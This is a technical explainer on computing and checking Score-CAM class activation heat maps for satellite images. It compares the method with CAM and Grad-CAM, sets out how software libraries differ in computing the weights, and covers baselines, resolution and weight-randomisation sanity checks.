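# Score-CAM heat maps on satellite images: computing them, checking them and testing them by removing regions

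## Class activation maps and satellite images

A class activation map is a heat map laid over an image to show which regions contributed most to the score an image-classifying neural network gave to one class. Computer vision researchers developed these maps on photographs of objects, and people who work with satellite images have since adopted them. They usually use one when a network has correctly labelled a satellite tile, a square image covering perhaps one kilometre by one kilometre of ground, and they want to know which part of the tile produced the label. This question is hardest when nobody could have specified the right answer beforehand. For example, Warnke and Runfola (2025), in *From Prediction to Explanation*, asked what in satellite images of cities allowed a network to tell riot locations from others.

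### How the network arrives at a score

The networks discussed here are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A digital image is a grid of numbers, with one number per pixel for each colour band. The first layer of a CNN holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights, for example three pixels by three. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It repeats this across the image. The sums form a new grid, called an activation map, with high values where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. Each filter has its own channel, so a layer with 512 filters has 512 channels and produces 512 activation maps. Most CNNs then set all negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU.

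The next layer applies its own filters to this stack of maps, and later layers respond to larger and more complex arrangements. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right labels. The grids shrink from the early layers to the later ones. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) adapted several networks to produce heat maps in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, and in most of them the last activation maps had 14 by 14 cells. On a tile one kilometre wide, each cell covers a square of ground about 70 metres across, and a heat map built from that layer has no finer detail.

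From the last activation maps the network computes one raw number per class, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function converts the logits into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(S_{c'})}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, $P_c$ is its value after softmax, and the sum runs over all classes. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, softmax gives 0.88 and 0.12. Either $S_c$ or $P_c$ can serve as the class score, but $P_c$ also rises when the logit of another class falls, so a region can raise $P_c$ without raising $S_c$.

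### From activation maps to a heat map

An activation map shows where a filter responded, but not whether that filter mattered for the class. Every class activation mapping method therefore finds a weight for each activation map, adds up the weighted maps and enlarges the sum to the size of the image. The methods differ in how they obtain the weights.

Zhou and colleagues, who introduced the class activation map, took the weights from the network itself. Their method needs a CNN with a particular ending: global average pooling, which reduces each activation map to its mean, followed by a single layer that multiplies each mean by a weight and adds up the results. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of activation map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ the number of cells in the map, and $w^c_k$ the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out a constant term, the logit is

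$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The right-hand side contains the same terms in another order, and its inner sum belongs to a single cell. That inner sum is the class activation map:

$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

For example, suppose there are two activation maps, each two cells by two. The first has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the second has rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). If their weights are 2 and −1, the class activation map has rows (6, 0) and (−2, 1). The mean of these four values, 1.25, is also the logit. The top left cell raised the logit most, while the bottom left cell lowered it.

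For networks of this kind, the map is an exact breakdown of the logit over the cells of the last layer, but not over the pixels of the image. Each cell's value depends on a wide surrounding area, but enlarging the map treats that value as if it came from the ground directly beneath the cell.

The method also has a price. Many CNNs have several layers between the last activation maps and the logits, so no single weight connects a map to a class. Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers and retrain, which in most cases cost 1 to 2 per cent in classification performance. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by taking the weights from gradients:

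$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

$y^c$ is again the logit of class $c$. The derivative $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which this logit changes as the activation in one cell rises, and $\alpha^c_k$, the weight of map $k$, is the average of these rates over all $Z$ cells. $L^c$ is the heat map before enlargement. The ReLU sets negative values to zero because cells with evidence against the class probably belong to other classes in the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps located objects less well without it. If a network ends the way Zhou and colleagues require, every derivative in map $k$ equals $w^c_k/Z$, and Grad-CAM reproduces the original class activation map, apart from a constant factor and the missing negative values.

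Grad-CAM takes little compute, with one forward pass and part of a backward pass per image. But a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and a deep network's logit may not keep changing at the same rate when a whole region appears or disappears. This is one reason Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) proposed Score-CAM, which weights each activation map by the score the network gives to the image when masked by that map.

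### Two senses of localising

Papers on heat maps use the word "localise" in two senses that are often confused. One is finding the object that a person would point to. Zhou and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They kept the part of each heat map above 20 per cent of its maximum, drew a box around the largest connected region and compared it with a box drawn by an annotator. With five guesses allowed per image, their best network failed on 42.9 per cent of the test images, and on 37.1 per cent after they refined the choice of boxes. This was a strong result for a network trained without boxes, since AlexNet, an earlier network trained with them, failed on 34.2 per cent.

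A heat map can also succeed by finding the pixels that the network used, which is usually called faithfulness. *Opening the Black-Box* (Höhl, Obadic and colleagues, 2024) defines faithfulness as how closely an explanation approximates the actual workings of the model. Selvaraju and colleagues were right to evaluate object localisation and faithfulness in separate experiments, because neither guarantees the other. In the photographs of hens that Zhou and colleagues print, the heat map covers the head, while an annotator's box encloses the whole bird. The map may well be faithful and still score lower on localisation.

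In satellite images, ships usually appear together with sea. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, point out that object localisation scores ignore such dependencies. If a network recognised ship tiles by the open water, a faithful heat map would highlight the water and score poorly against the annotator's box around the ship. A map that outlined the ship would score well but mislead its reader about what the network uses.

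Where an object defines the class, a good network arguably ought to use that object, so a heat map's agreement with the object's box is weak evidence of faithfulness. This argument does not apply to poverty or riots. Höhl and colleagues describe a study in which Abitbol and Karsai related average household income to the layout of cities. Nobody could draw a box around income in an image, but Abitbol and Karsai could compare their Grad-CAM maps with land-cover classes. They found that commercial and residential areas were associated with low income and natural areas with higher income. Warnke and Runfola likewise remark that the features indicative of riots are not well-defined objects. Their images date from one to two days before the event, so they show no riot for an annotator to mark.

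That leaves faithfulness as the only sense of localising still at issue, and it is hard to judge by eye. Höhl and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept explanations that fit one's expectations and ignore those that do not. A bright patch over a market square is likely to convince someone who already believes that riots start in market squares, whether or not the network used the square. There is also no independent record of which pixels the network used. Checking faithfulness therefore requires changing the image or the network and measuring what happens to the output or the heat map.

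### How satellite tiles differ from photographs of objects

Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mission Critical* that satellite data is a distinct modality for machine learning and that researchers often apply approaches ill-suited to it. Class activation maps are a fair example, because their early tests used ImageNet, where the photographer has typically framed one main object against a background.

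A satellite tile has no background in this sense. As Klotz and colleagues observe, all its regions belong to some class of land use or land cover, and one tile often carries several labels. Often, though, a single class fills the tile. The tiles in one of their datasets are 120 pixels wide at half a metre per pixel, so each spans 60 metres of ground, less than the width of many fields. Comparing a heat map with a reference outline is uninformative when one class fills the tile. One common measure is the share of the most highlighted pixels that fall inside the outline of the class. If the class covers the whole tile, every pixel falls inside, so any heat map gets the perfect score of 1.

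Preferring compact heat maps fails for the same reason. Klotz and colleagues measured how concentrated two heat maps were for a tile labelled as forest and covered almost entirely by trees. One method, which hides patches of the image in turn and records how much the class score drops, highlighted the forest evenly and scored 0.08. The other, which passes the class score backwards through the layers, highlighted one small area and scored 0.47. Klotz and colleagues consider the second map misleading, even though it scored higher. The even map was better because the same texture recurs all over the tile and the network can draw on any part of it.

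Repetition also causes trouble when the class does consist of objects. Klotz and colleagues cite a scene with five aircraft in which Grad-CAM localised only one, and they trace the failure to the averaging of gradients. Take two aircraft that activate the same map, each covering $N$ of its $Z$ cells, with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ at the two aircraft and zero elsewhere. The weight of the map is then

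$$\alpha = \frac{N}{Z}(g_1 + g_2)$$

which is one number for both aircraft, dominated by the larger gradient. This explains why Grad-CAM cannot weight two objects separately within one activation map. It does not quite explain why an aircraft should vanish, since a shared weight applied to two equal activations would light up both. For one to fade, it must activate the map more weakly, or activate different maps that receive lower weights. Both are likely enough when the objects differ in size or surroundings.

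Objects vary in size much more in overhead images than in ordinary photographs. According to Höhl and colleagues, a satellite image can cover thousands of square kilometres. In the images that Warnke and Runfola used, a pixel is 3 to 4 metres wide, so a car takes up little more than one pixel and an airport is hundreds of pixels across. A cell 70 metres across can contain a house, its garden and the street in front, and the heat map cannot separate them. Höhl and colleagues report that the scale of overhead images makes it hard to locate objects accurately with Grad-CAM, and that several groups have modified the method in response. Feng and colleagues, working on small targets in radar images, shrank the image to the size of the activation map instead of enlarging the map.

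Many satellite sensors record more than red, green and blue. Höhl and colleagues list hyperspectral images, which have many narrow bands, as well as radar and laser measurements. A class activation map has one value per position, so it cannot show whether the network relied on the near-infrared band or the visible ones. Some researchers have developed variants for hyperspectral images that produce a three-dimensional map, with a value for each band at each position. Warnke and Runfola instead count limited spectral information among the difficulties of satellite imagery, mostly because they were considering different images, which contained only the visible bands.

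### How often researchers test their heat maps

Few remote sensing researchers test borrowed methods before relying on them, though these differences are a reason to do so. Höhl and colleagues searched three literature databases for work on explainable AI in remote sensing published between January 2017 and October 2023. They kept 147 papers and added 60 from their own collections. Of these papers, 72 used methods from the group in which the review places class activation maps, and most of those used some variant of the maps. The only larger group, with 94 papers, was methods that fit a simple substitute model around a prediction.

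The review identifies 15 studies that evaluated their explanations quantitatively. Over 90 per cent of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, often a few heat maps chosen by the authors. Klotz and colleagues, writing in 2025, still rely on this review for the state of the field, but give the count as 16 of about 200. They attribute the neglect partly to a lack of clear guidelines for assessing explanations of satellite images.

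Tests with human users are rarer still. Höhl and colleagues found one, in which five crop-modelling experts judged explanations of a crop model. Such tests are also rare in explainable AI generally. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found human evaluations in 128 of 18,254 papers. These studies measure whether people find an explanation useful, but people can find a heat map useful even when it is unfaithful to the model.

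Class activation maps are better tested than other methods in the review, because the few quantitative studies concentrate on them, but not all the results are reassuring. One study measured how the output changed when parts of the image were hidden and found that the Grad-CAM maps had low faithfulness.

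## Computing a Score-CAM heat map

Score-CAM forms the same weighted sum of activation maps as the earlier methods but finds the weights by experiment. It turns each activation map into a mask that dims the tile wherever the filter responded weakly, then runs the network on the dimmed tile and records the class score. A filter gets a large weight if the areas it responded to are enough on their own to produce a high class score.

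### Two complaints about gradients

Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid gradients, which they consider prone to saturation and to what they call false confidence. A function saturates when it flattens out, so that its gradient is near zero even though its input matters. The sigmoid function, for example, maps any number to between 0 and 1. An input of 6 gives 0.998, and the slope there is only 0.0025. If a tile reaches 6 because it contains a market, the small slope makes the market look unimportant, even though removing it might lower the input to 0 and the output to 0.5. ReLU has a similar defect, since its slope is zero for all negative inputs. Wang and colleagues add that gradients in deep networks are often noisy.

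How far gradient saturation counts against Grad-CAM depends on the network. Selvaraju and colleagues took the gradient of the logit, so a flat softmax does not affect it, but flattening between the last activation maps and the logit can. Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on VGG16, an older CNN with several layers between those two points. Warnke and Runfola used ResNet18, an 18-layer CNN that has only global average pooling and one layer of weights there. In ResNet18, the gradients that Grad-CAM averages are therefore the same on every image and cannot vanish or pick up noise. Saturation is no reason to prefer Score-CAM for a riot classifier of this type.

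False confidence means that Grad-CAM gives a large weight to an activation map whose region adds little to the class score. Wang and colleagues picked activation maps at random, enlarged them, kept only the part of the image that each map highlighted and measured how much the score rose above that of an all-zero baseline. In their example, three maps have Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, and the map with the largest weight, which covers a head, raised the score least. Wang and colleagues suspect that false confidence comes from vanishing gradients and from averaging the gradients.

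The example is weaker evidence against Grad-CAM than it looks, because Grad-CAM multiplies each weight by the map's activations. In a network that ends like ResNet18, a map adds its weight times its mean activation to the logit. A weight of 0.035 and a mean activation of 1 add 0.035, whereas a weight of 0.021 and a mean activation of 3 add 0.063. Ranking these two maps by weight would put them in the wrong order, but the heat map would still show the second map's region as brighter. Wang and colleagues write that such counterexamples are easy to find, which may be true, but a reversed order of weights does not prove that the heat map is wrong.

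A person looking at a heat map usually wants to know what a whole region contributes. Score-CAM shows the network that region and records the score, which comes closer to measuring that contribution than a gradient does.

### From activation maps to masks

Suppose the network is ResNet18 and the tile measures 224 by 224 pixels. The program first runs an ordinary forward pass and stores the activation maps of one layer. Wang and colleagues allow any convolutional layer but prefer the last, where feature extraction ends. In ResNet18 this layer has 512 channels, and each map has 7 by 7 cells.

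Each activation map $A^k$ then becomes a mask $H^k$. The program enlarges the map to the size of the tile and rescales its values to the range from 0 to 1:

$$H^k = s(\mathrm{Up}(A^k)), \qquad s(A) = \frac{A - \min A}{\max A - \min A}$$

$\mathrm{Up}$ stands for the enlargement, which most programs do by bilinear interpolation, filling the space between the centres of the cells with weighted averages of the nearest cells. The function $s$ subtracts the map's smallest value and divides by the range, so a map with the values 0, 2, 4 and 8 gives a mask with the values 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Wang and colleagues chose graded masks because a mask of zeros and ones suits single pixels better than regions.

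After rescaling, a second map with the values 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08 gives exactly the same mask, although its filter barely responded. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the developers of ScoreCAM++, a later variant, similarly argue that the scaling can hide the difference between high- and low-priority activations. The weak map still adds little to the final sum, because the sum uses the original activations, which are tiny. But if the weights have to add up to 1, the weak map can take weight from other maps.

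A map with the same value everywhere causes a different problem, because the formula then divides zero by zero. This happens whenever a filter does not respond anywhere on a tile. InterpretDL, a software library with a version of Score-CAM, checks for this case and leaves the map unchanged. Without such a check, a program can produce undefined numbers that spread to the whole heat map.

Next, the program multiplies the tile by the mask, pixel by pixel and in every colour band. It runs the network on the result and subtracts the score of a baseline image:

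$$C(A^k) = f(X \circ H^k) - f(X_b)$$

Here $X$ is the tile, $\circ$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, $f$ is the class score and $X_b$ is the baseline image. Wang and colleagues call $C(A^k)$ the channel-wise increase of confidence. They set the baseline image to zero in all their experiments. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, mention other baselines that researchers have used, including uniform grey and a blurred copy of the image.

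These other baselines do not quite fit the formula, because multiplying by a mask fades the hidden parts of the tile towards zero whatever $X_b$ is. With a blurred baseline, the subtraction compares a tile whose hidden parts fade to zero with one that is blurred all over, so the difference mixes the effect of the visible region with the effect of replacing blur with zeros in the hidden parts. Fading the hidden parts towards the baseline instead, as in $X \circ H^k + X_b \circ (1 - H^k)$, would avoid this. When $X_b = 0$, this expression reduces to $X \circ H^k$.

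The last step combines the maps:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha^c_k = C(A^k)$$

The sum uses the original activation maps, so $L^c$ also has 7 by 7 cells. As in Grad-CAM, ReLU sets cells with evidence against the class to zero. The program then enlarges $L^c$ to the size of the tile and usually rescales it to the range 0 to 1.

The final rescaling sets the brightest pixel of every heat map to 1, so brightness does not indicate how high the class score was. Wang and colleagues print a photograph of a dog and a cat that VGG16 labelled "bull mastiff" with 49.6 per cent confidence and "tiger cat" with 0.2 per cent. Score-CAM produced a clear heat map for each label. Likewise, a satellite tile can have a bright heat map whether the network was sure of a riot location or almost ruled it out. A threshold of 0.8 selects the pixels close to the maximum of their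 own tile, regardless of the tile's class score.

### Three versions of the weights

Everything so far is straightforward to program except the weights, which Wang and colleagues describe in three ways that do not agree. Their formal definition, shown above, uses the plain rise in the class score. Their pseudocode instead works with logits and passes the rises through a softmax:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{\exp(S_k - S_b)}{\sum_{j} \exp(S_j - S_b)}$$

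In this formula, $S_k$ is the logit of class $c$ for the tile masked by map $k$, $S_b$ is the logit for the baseline image, and the sum runs over all channels. According to a comment in the pseudocode, the weights should add up to 1. The accompanying text recommends "post-softmax" scores, on the grounds that raw logits vary unpredictably from one forward pass to the next.

Part of the confusion arises because "softmax" can refer to two operations. A softmax over classes compares the classes for one masked tile and gives the value $P_c$. A softmax over channels compares the 512 masked tiles for one class and gives weights that add up to 1. In the text, "softmax" seems to mean the softmax over classes, since the text contrasts its recommendation with using the logit as the weight.

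The example that Wang and colleagues give is consistent with a softmax over either classes or channels. With logits as weights, the heat map for "cat" covered both the dog and the cat in a photograph, and with softmax it covered only the cat. A softmax over classes would have this effect because a visible dog lowers the value for "cat". A softmax over channels would too, because the exponential function increases the weight of the masks that reveal the cat relative to the other masks.

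The choice matters for the heat map, and the algebra shows how. In the softmax over channels, the factor $\exp(-S_b)$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(S_k - S_b)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j - S_b)} = \frac{\exp(S_k)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}$$

The baseline image therefore has no influence on the result, so its score need not be computed. Every weight is also positive, even for a map whose region pulled the class score below that of the baseline. If the activations are non-negative as well, the weighted sum has no negative cells and ReLU doesn't change it. The activations are non-negative when the program reads them after the network's own ReLU. The last block of layers in ResNet18 ends with a ReLU, but the output of the last filters before that ReLU can contain negative values.

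With logits as input, the softmax over channels can also put nearly all the weight on one map. If one masked tile has a logit 10 higher than the other 511, which are all equal, its map gets 98 per cent of the weight, and the heat map shows little more than where one filter responded. The size of the gaps between logits depends partly on the network's overall logit scale. Doubling all the logits leaves the predicted labels unchanged but squares the ratio between any two of these weights.

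Feeding values of $P_c$ into the softmax over channels has the opposite effect. Two such values differ by at most 1, so the ratio of two weights is at most

$$\frac{\exp(1)}{\exp(0)} = e \approx 2.72$$

Equal weights for 512 channels would be 0.0020 each, and this recipe keeps every weight between 0.0007 and 0.0053. The heat map is therefore close to a plain average of the activation maps, and that average is the same for every class. The heat map mainly shows where the filters responded, with only slightly more weight on those that matter for riots. It may therefore emphasise strongly activated regions that are irrelevant to the class, which *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) lists as a weakness of Score-CAM.

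### A worked example

Suppose a tile contains a market, a road junction and a bare field, and each activates one filter that does not respond to the other two. The activations are 1 at the market, 2 at the junction and 5 at the field. The network has two classes, riot and non-riot. The riot logit is 4 with only the market visible, 2 with only the junction visible and 1 with only the field visible. The corresponding non-riot logits are 1.06, 1.59 and 2.39, so the softmax over classes gives riot values of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.20. The baseline image gets a riot value of 0.5.

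| Source of the weights | Weights for market, junction, field | Heat map at market, junction, field (maximum = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Logits, softmax over channels | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 1.00, 0.27, 0.25 |
| Class probabilities, softmax over channels | 0.46, 0.32, 0.22 | 0.42, 0.60, 1.00 |
| Class probabilities, divided by their sum | 0.54, 0.34, 0.11 | 0.79, 1.00, 0.83 |
| Rise in class probability over the baseline | 0.45, 0.10, −0.30 | 1.00, 0.44, 0.00 |

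All four recipes rank the three filters in the same order but space their weights differently, and the activations then determine which place is brightest. Keeping only the pixels above 0.8 leaves the market in the maps built from logits or from the rise over the baseline. With class probabilities passed through a softmax over channels, the same threshold leaves the field alone, although the network scored the field at only 0.20. With the probabilities divided by their sum, it leaves the junction and the field.

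The disagreement arises only because the three activations differ. If they were equal, the market would be brightest in every row. Real activation maps also differ in strength, and a map with a strong response over large parts of a city can make up for its small weight, as the field does here.

The baseline matters only in the last row, where it turns the weight of the field negative. It is more important for a riot classifier than it was for Wang and colleagues, whose network had 1,000 classes. With that many classes, a blank image can easily get a score near zero for the class in question, so it is reasonable to replace the baseline's score with zero, as Englebert and colleagues do in all their experiments. With two classes, the scores for riot and non-riot add up to 1 even for a blank image, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. If a blank tile got 0.9 for riot, nearly all the rises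 for riot would be negative and ReLU would erase most of the heat map.

Even without a softmax over channels, high confidence scores can make the weights nearly equal. If a classifier gives 0.99 or more for almost every masked tile, the class probabilities barely differ and the heat map is again close to an average of the activation maps. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes this dependence on confidence in general terms. The problem could well affect a riot classifier, because softmax outputs are biased towards high values, as Warnke and Runfola note.

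### What existing programs do

Researchers and programmers have settled the ambiguity in different ways. InterpretDL uses the class probabilities directly as weights, with no baseline and no softmax over channels. Its programmers have also disabled the final ReLU, which would have no effect if the activations are non-negative. *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022) describes the same weights for a network that identifies speakers from recordings.

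Sasaoka, Koyama and colleagues (2023) use the formal definition in *Visualizing convolutional neural network for classifying gravitational waves from core-collapse supernovae*. They subtract the score of a black image and use the resulting increase unchanged.

The widely used library pytorch-grad-cam follows the pseudocode more closely. One published copy of its code takes the network's output for the chosen class, leaves out the baseline and applies a softmax over channels. It does not check whether the output is a logit or a probability, so a user whose network ends in a softmax over classes gets the near-average described above without a warning. This mistake is easy to make because advice differs between libraries. The documentation of tf-keras-vis, a similar library, recommends removing the network's final softmax for all its visualisation methods except Score-CAM. Anyone who applied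 that exception to pytorch-grad-cam would feed probabilities into the softmax over channels. The copy of pytorch-grad-cam also does not guard against maps that have the same value everywhere.

The TorchCAM library subtracts the logits of the unmasked tile, rather than those of a blank one, before applying a softmax over channels. This doesn't change the weights, because the same number is subtracted for every channel and cancels in the softmax. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) also allows the input image as the baseline, but its printed formula omits the softmax. With this baseline, that formula would make most weights negative, because a masked tile usually scores lower than the unmasked one, and ReLU would then leave little of the heat map.

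Warnke and Runfola write that they followed the implementation of Wang and colleagues, using the last convolutional layer. This description fits any of the versions above, so two teams could follow it with the same network and tiles and still produce heat maps that highlight different ground. Naming the program and its version, and stating whether the scores were logits or probabilities, would remove the doubt. Of the four recipes, the softmax over channels with probabilities as input is the one to avoid, since it discards most of the information that the extra forward passes produced.

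### Running time

Score-CAM is slow because it needs a forward pass for each channel. ResNet18 has 512 channels in its last layer, so each tile requires 512 passes in addition to the one that produces the activation maps. Warnke and Runfola tested their classifier on 6,490 tiles, and computing heat maps for all of them would take about 3.3 million passes. Grad-CAM would need 6,490 forward passes and as many partial backward passes.

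The difference in time is smaller than the difference in the number of passes, because a graphics processor can handle many masked tiles at once. By default, pytorch-grad-cam processes them in batches of 16 and TorchCAM in batches of 32. The benchmark in OpenI's *torch cam main*, a copy of TorchCAM's documentation, gives about 305 milliseconds per image for Score-CAM with ResNet18 on a graphics processor, compared with 3.7 milliseconds for Grad-CAM and 0.1 for the original class activation map. At that rate, 6,490 tiles take 33 minutes with Score-CAM and 24 seconds with Grad-CAM.

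Other measurements show a wider gap. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) reports an average of 4.04 seconds per ImageNet image for Score-CAM and 0.028 seconds for Grad-CAM, a factor of 144. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) states that methods that don't use gradients typically take hundreds of times longer and considers this an obstacle to using them on large datasets. This is only a modest obstacle for a few thousand tiles. At 4 seconds each, the 6,490 tiles would take a little over seven hours, so a research group can process them overnight.

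Computing time grows when a study needs many heat maps per tile, for instance to compare several layers, several classes or many retrained copies of a network. Comparing classes adds the least time, since each forward pass yields the scores of all classes at once. A program that stores these scores can build the riot map and the non-riot map from the same 512 passes. Faster variants of Score-CAM reduce the number of passes by grouping similar activation maps.

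### Resolution

Score-CAM uses 512 passes to compute a heat map with only 49 independent values. ResNet18 reduces the width of an image by a factor of 32, so a tile 224 pixels wide yields a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell covers about 2 per cent of the tile. If the tile shows one square kilometre, a cell is 143 metres wide and covers two hectares, which in some places is enough for several city blocks. Warnke and Runfola's tiles have pixels 3 to 4 metres wide. If one of these tiles enters ResNet18 without resizing, the grid has a few more cells, each 96 to 128 metres wide.

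The smooth outlines of a published heat map come from the enlargement. Take a grid in which one cell has the value 1 and all the others are zero. Bilinear interpolation turns it into a bump that falls from 1 at the centre of the cell to 0 at the centres of its neighbours. The area where the bump exceeds a threshold $t$, measured in cells, is

$$4\,\big[(1 - t) + t \ln t\big]$$

The patch above a threshold of 0.5 covers 0.61 of a cell, and the patch above 0.8 covers 0.09 of a cell. On a square kilometre with a 7 by 7 grid, the patch above 0.8 would cover about 1,750 square metres, roughly the plot of one large building. Interpolation always puts the patch in the middle of the cell, and the grid contains no information about where within the cell's two hectares the evidence lay, so a reader can't conclude from the patch that the network picked out that building.

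The coarse grid also affects the weights. Each cell responds to a wider area than the ground directly beneath it, but the mask reveals mainly that ground. If a filter responded to a road that enters the cell from outside, the mask may cut off most of the road. The score is then lower than it would be with the complete road, and the filter gets too small a weight. Grad-CAM uses the same coarse grid but avoids this error because it never runs the network on a masked tile.

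An earlier layer gives a finer grid. In ResNet18, the layers before the last reduction in size produce grids of 14 by 14 cells and have 256 channels, so Score-CAM needs half as many passes. But their filters respond to simpler patterns that are less directly related to the class. A network with few layers partly avoids this trade-off. Sasaoka and colleagues chose a CNN with only two convolutional layers partly because it gave higher-resolution heat maps. It worked well on their spectrograms, images that show how the frequencies in a signal change over time, but two layers would probably be too few for satellite images of cities.

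### What zero looks like

Masking multiplies pixel values by numbers between 0 and 1, so the hidden parts of a tile approach zero. The colour that zero represents depends on whether the masking happens before or after the image is normalised. Most programs normalise an image before the network receives it, subtracting the mean of each colour band and dividing by its standard deviation. Wang and colleagues used the usual ImageNet figures, with means of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 for red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 1.

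Let $x$ be the original value of a pixel in one band, $\mu$ the mean of that band and $h$ the value of the mask. If the program masks first and normalises afterwards, the network receives the equivalent of a pixel with the value

$$h\,x$$

which turns black as $h$ approaches 0. If the program normalises first, as pytorch-grad-cam expects its users to do, the equivalent pixel is

$$\mu + h\,(x - \mu)$$

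which approaches the mean colour, a slightly warm grey. For a bright roof with a red value of 0.9 and a mask value of 0.5, masking first gives 0.45 and normalising first gives 0.69. A dark street with a red value of 0.1 changes to 0.05 in one case and 0.29 in the other. Masking first therefore darkens everything, while normalising first reduces contrast, darkening the roof and brightening the street.

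The two procedures can produce different weights, because neither black nor grey is neutral to a network trained on cities. Black may resemble deep water or shadow, and uniform grey may resemble a large concrete surface. The ImageNet means are averages over photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects, so they may not match the average colour of a satellite tile. Zero has a natural meaning in some fields. Sasaoka and colleagues, for example, scaled their spectrograms to the range from 0 to 1, so zero stands for the weakest signal in the image. No colour has this meaning on a satellite tile, because every pixel shows some kind of land or water.

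Because of this ambiguity, "a baseline of zero" does not fully describe an experiment. Wang and colleagues report their normalisation right before they set the baseline to zero, which suggests that their baseline was the mean colour. Sasaoka and colleagues describe theirs as black. Both use the formula $f(X \circ H^k) - f(X_b)$, but for a photograph these two baselines would be different images.

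### One weight for each activation map

Wang and colleagues also present Score-CAM as an improvement for images that contain several objects of one class. In their example photograph, Grad-CAM concentrates on one object, while Score-CAM covers all of them. They say that each object with a high score can be highlighted independently of the others. The formula does not support this in general, although it would be useful on satellite tiles, which often contain dozens of similar buildings.

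Like Grad-CAM, Score-CAM gives each activation map a single weight for the whole tile, so two markets that activate every filter equally are equally bright in the heat map, whatever the weights are. Suppose the network gives a riot value of 0.9 when given only the northern market and 0.3 when given only the southern one, perhaps because of the streets around them. A filter that responds equally to both produces a mask that reveals both, and the masked tile might score 0.9. The filter's high weight then applies to the southern market as well. When Score-CAM covers more objects than Grad-CAM, it must be because it gives larger weights to the filters that respond to them.

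Score-CAM can also miss regions that matter only in combination. Suppose a network gives a riot value of 0.95 to a market beside a wide road, but only 0.5 to either one alone, the same as to a blank tile. If no filter responds to both places, each masked tile shows one of them and scores 0.5. Both rises are zero, so the heat map leaves out the two places that produced the label. The reverse happens when either of two stadiums is enough for a value of 0.95. Each gets a large weight, although removing one of them would not change the network's answer.

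Englebert and colleagues propose a second kind of weight that measures how much the score falls when the mask hides a region:

$$\alpha^{c}_k = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f(X) - f(X \circ (1 - H^k))\big)$$

Hiding either the market or the road lowers the riot value from 0.95 to 0.5, so each gets a weight of 0.45. Hiding only one of the two stadiums changes nothing, so both get a weight of zero. Showing a region tests whether it is sufficient for the score, while hiding it tests whether the score depends on it. Englebert and colleagues also combine the two measurements in a single weight, reasoning that an important region should raise the score when visible and lower it when hidden. Standard Score-CAM measures only the effect of showing a region, so hiding a bright patch on its heat map may not change the classification.

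## Testing whether the heat map depends on the model

A heat map can look sensible on a satellite tile even when the network's training had little effect on the map. Before removing any part of the tile, researchers can check for this fault by scrambling the network's weights, computing the map for another class, training a network that cannot use part of the image, or comparing the map with the outline of a known object.

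### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the parameter randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The test replaces a network's weights with random numbers and checks whether the heat map changes. The weights store what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot explain what it learned. The researchers illustrated the danger with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no trained network, yet its output looked much like the maps from several popular methods.

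The tester computes a heat map with the trained network, replaces some or all of the weights with random ones, and computes the map again for the same image and class. A large change counts as a pass. In the cascading version, the tester randomizes the output layer first, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the first layer. In the independent version, the tester randomizes only one layer at a time. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by rank correlation, which is based on the order of the pixels from dimmest to brightest, and by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is based on comparisons of small patches.

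Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients in the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed. But Grad-CAM's result depends on how similarity is measured. By SSIM, its maps from Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, stayed about as similar to the originals as Guided Backpropagation's did.

Wang and colleagues ran the cascading version of the test on Score-CAM and reported that it passed. As evidence they printed a row of heat maps, without a similarity score. Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging by eye, mainly because people can miss a change. In some of their maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after the signed rank correlation had fallen to zero. Seeing a change is better evidence than seeing none, but a few pictures do not show how large the change is on average.

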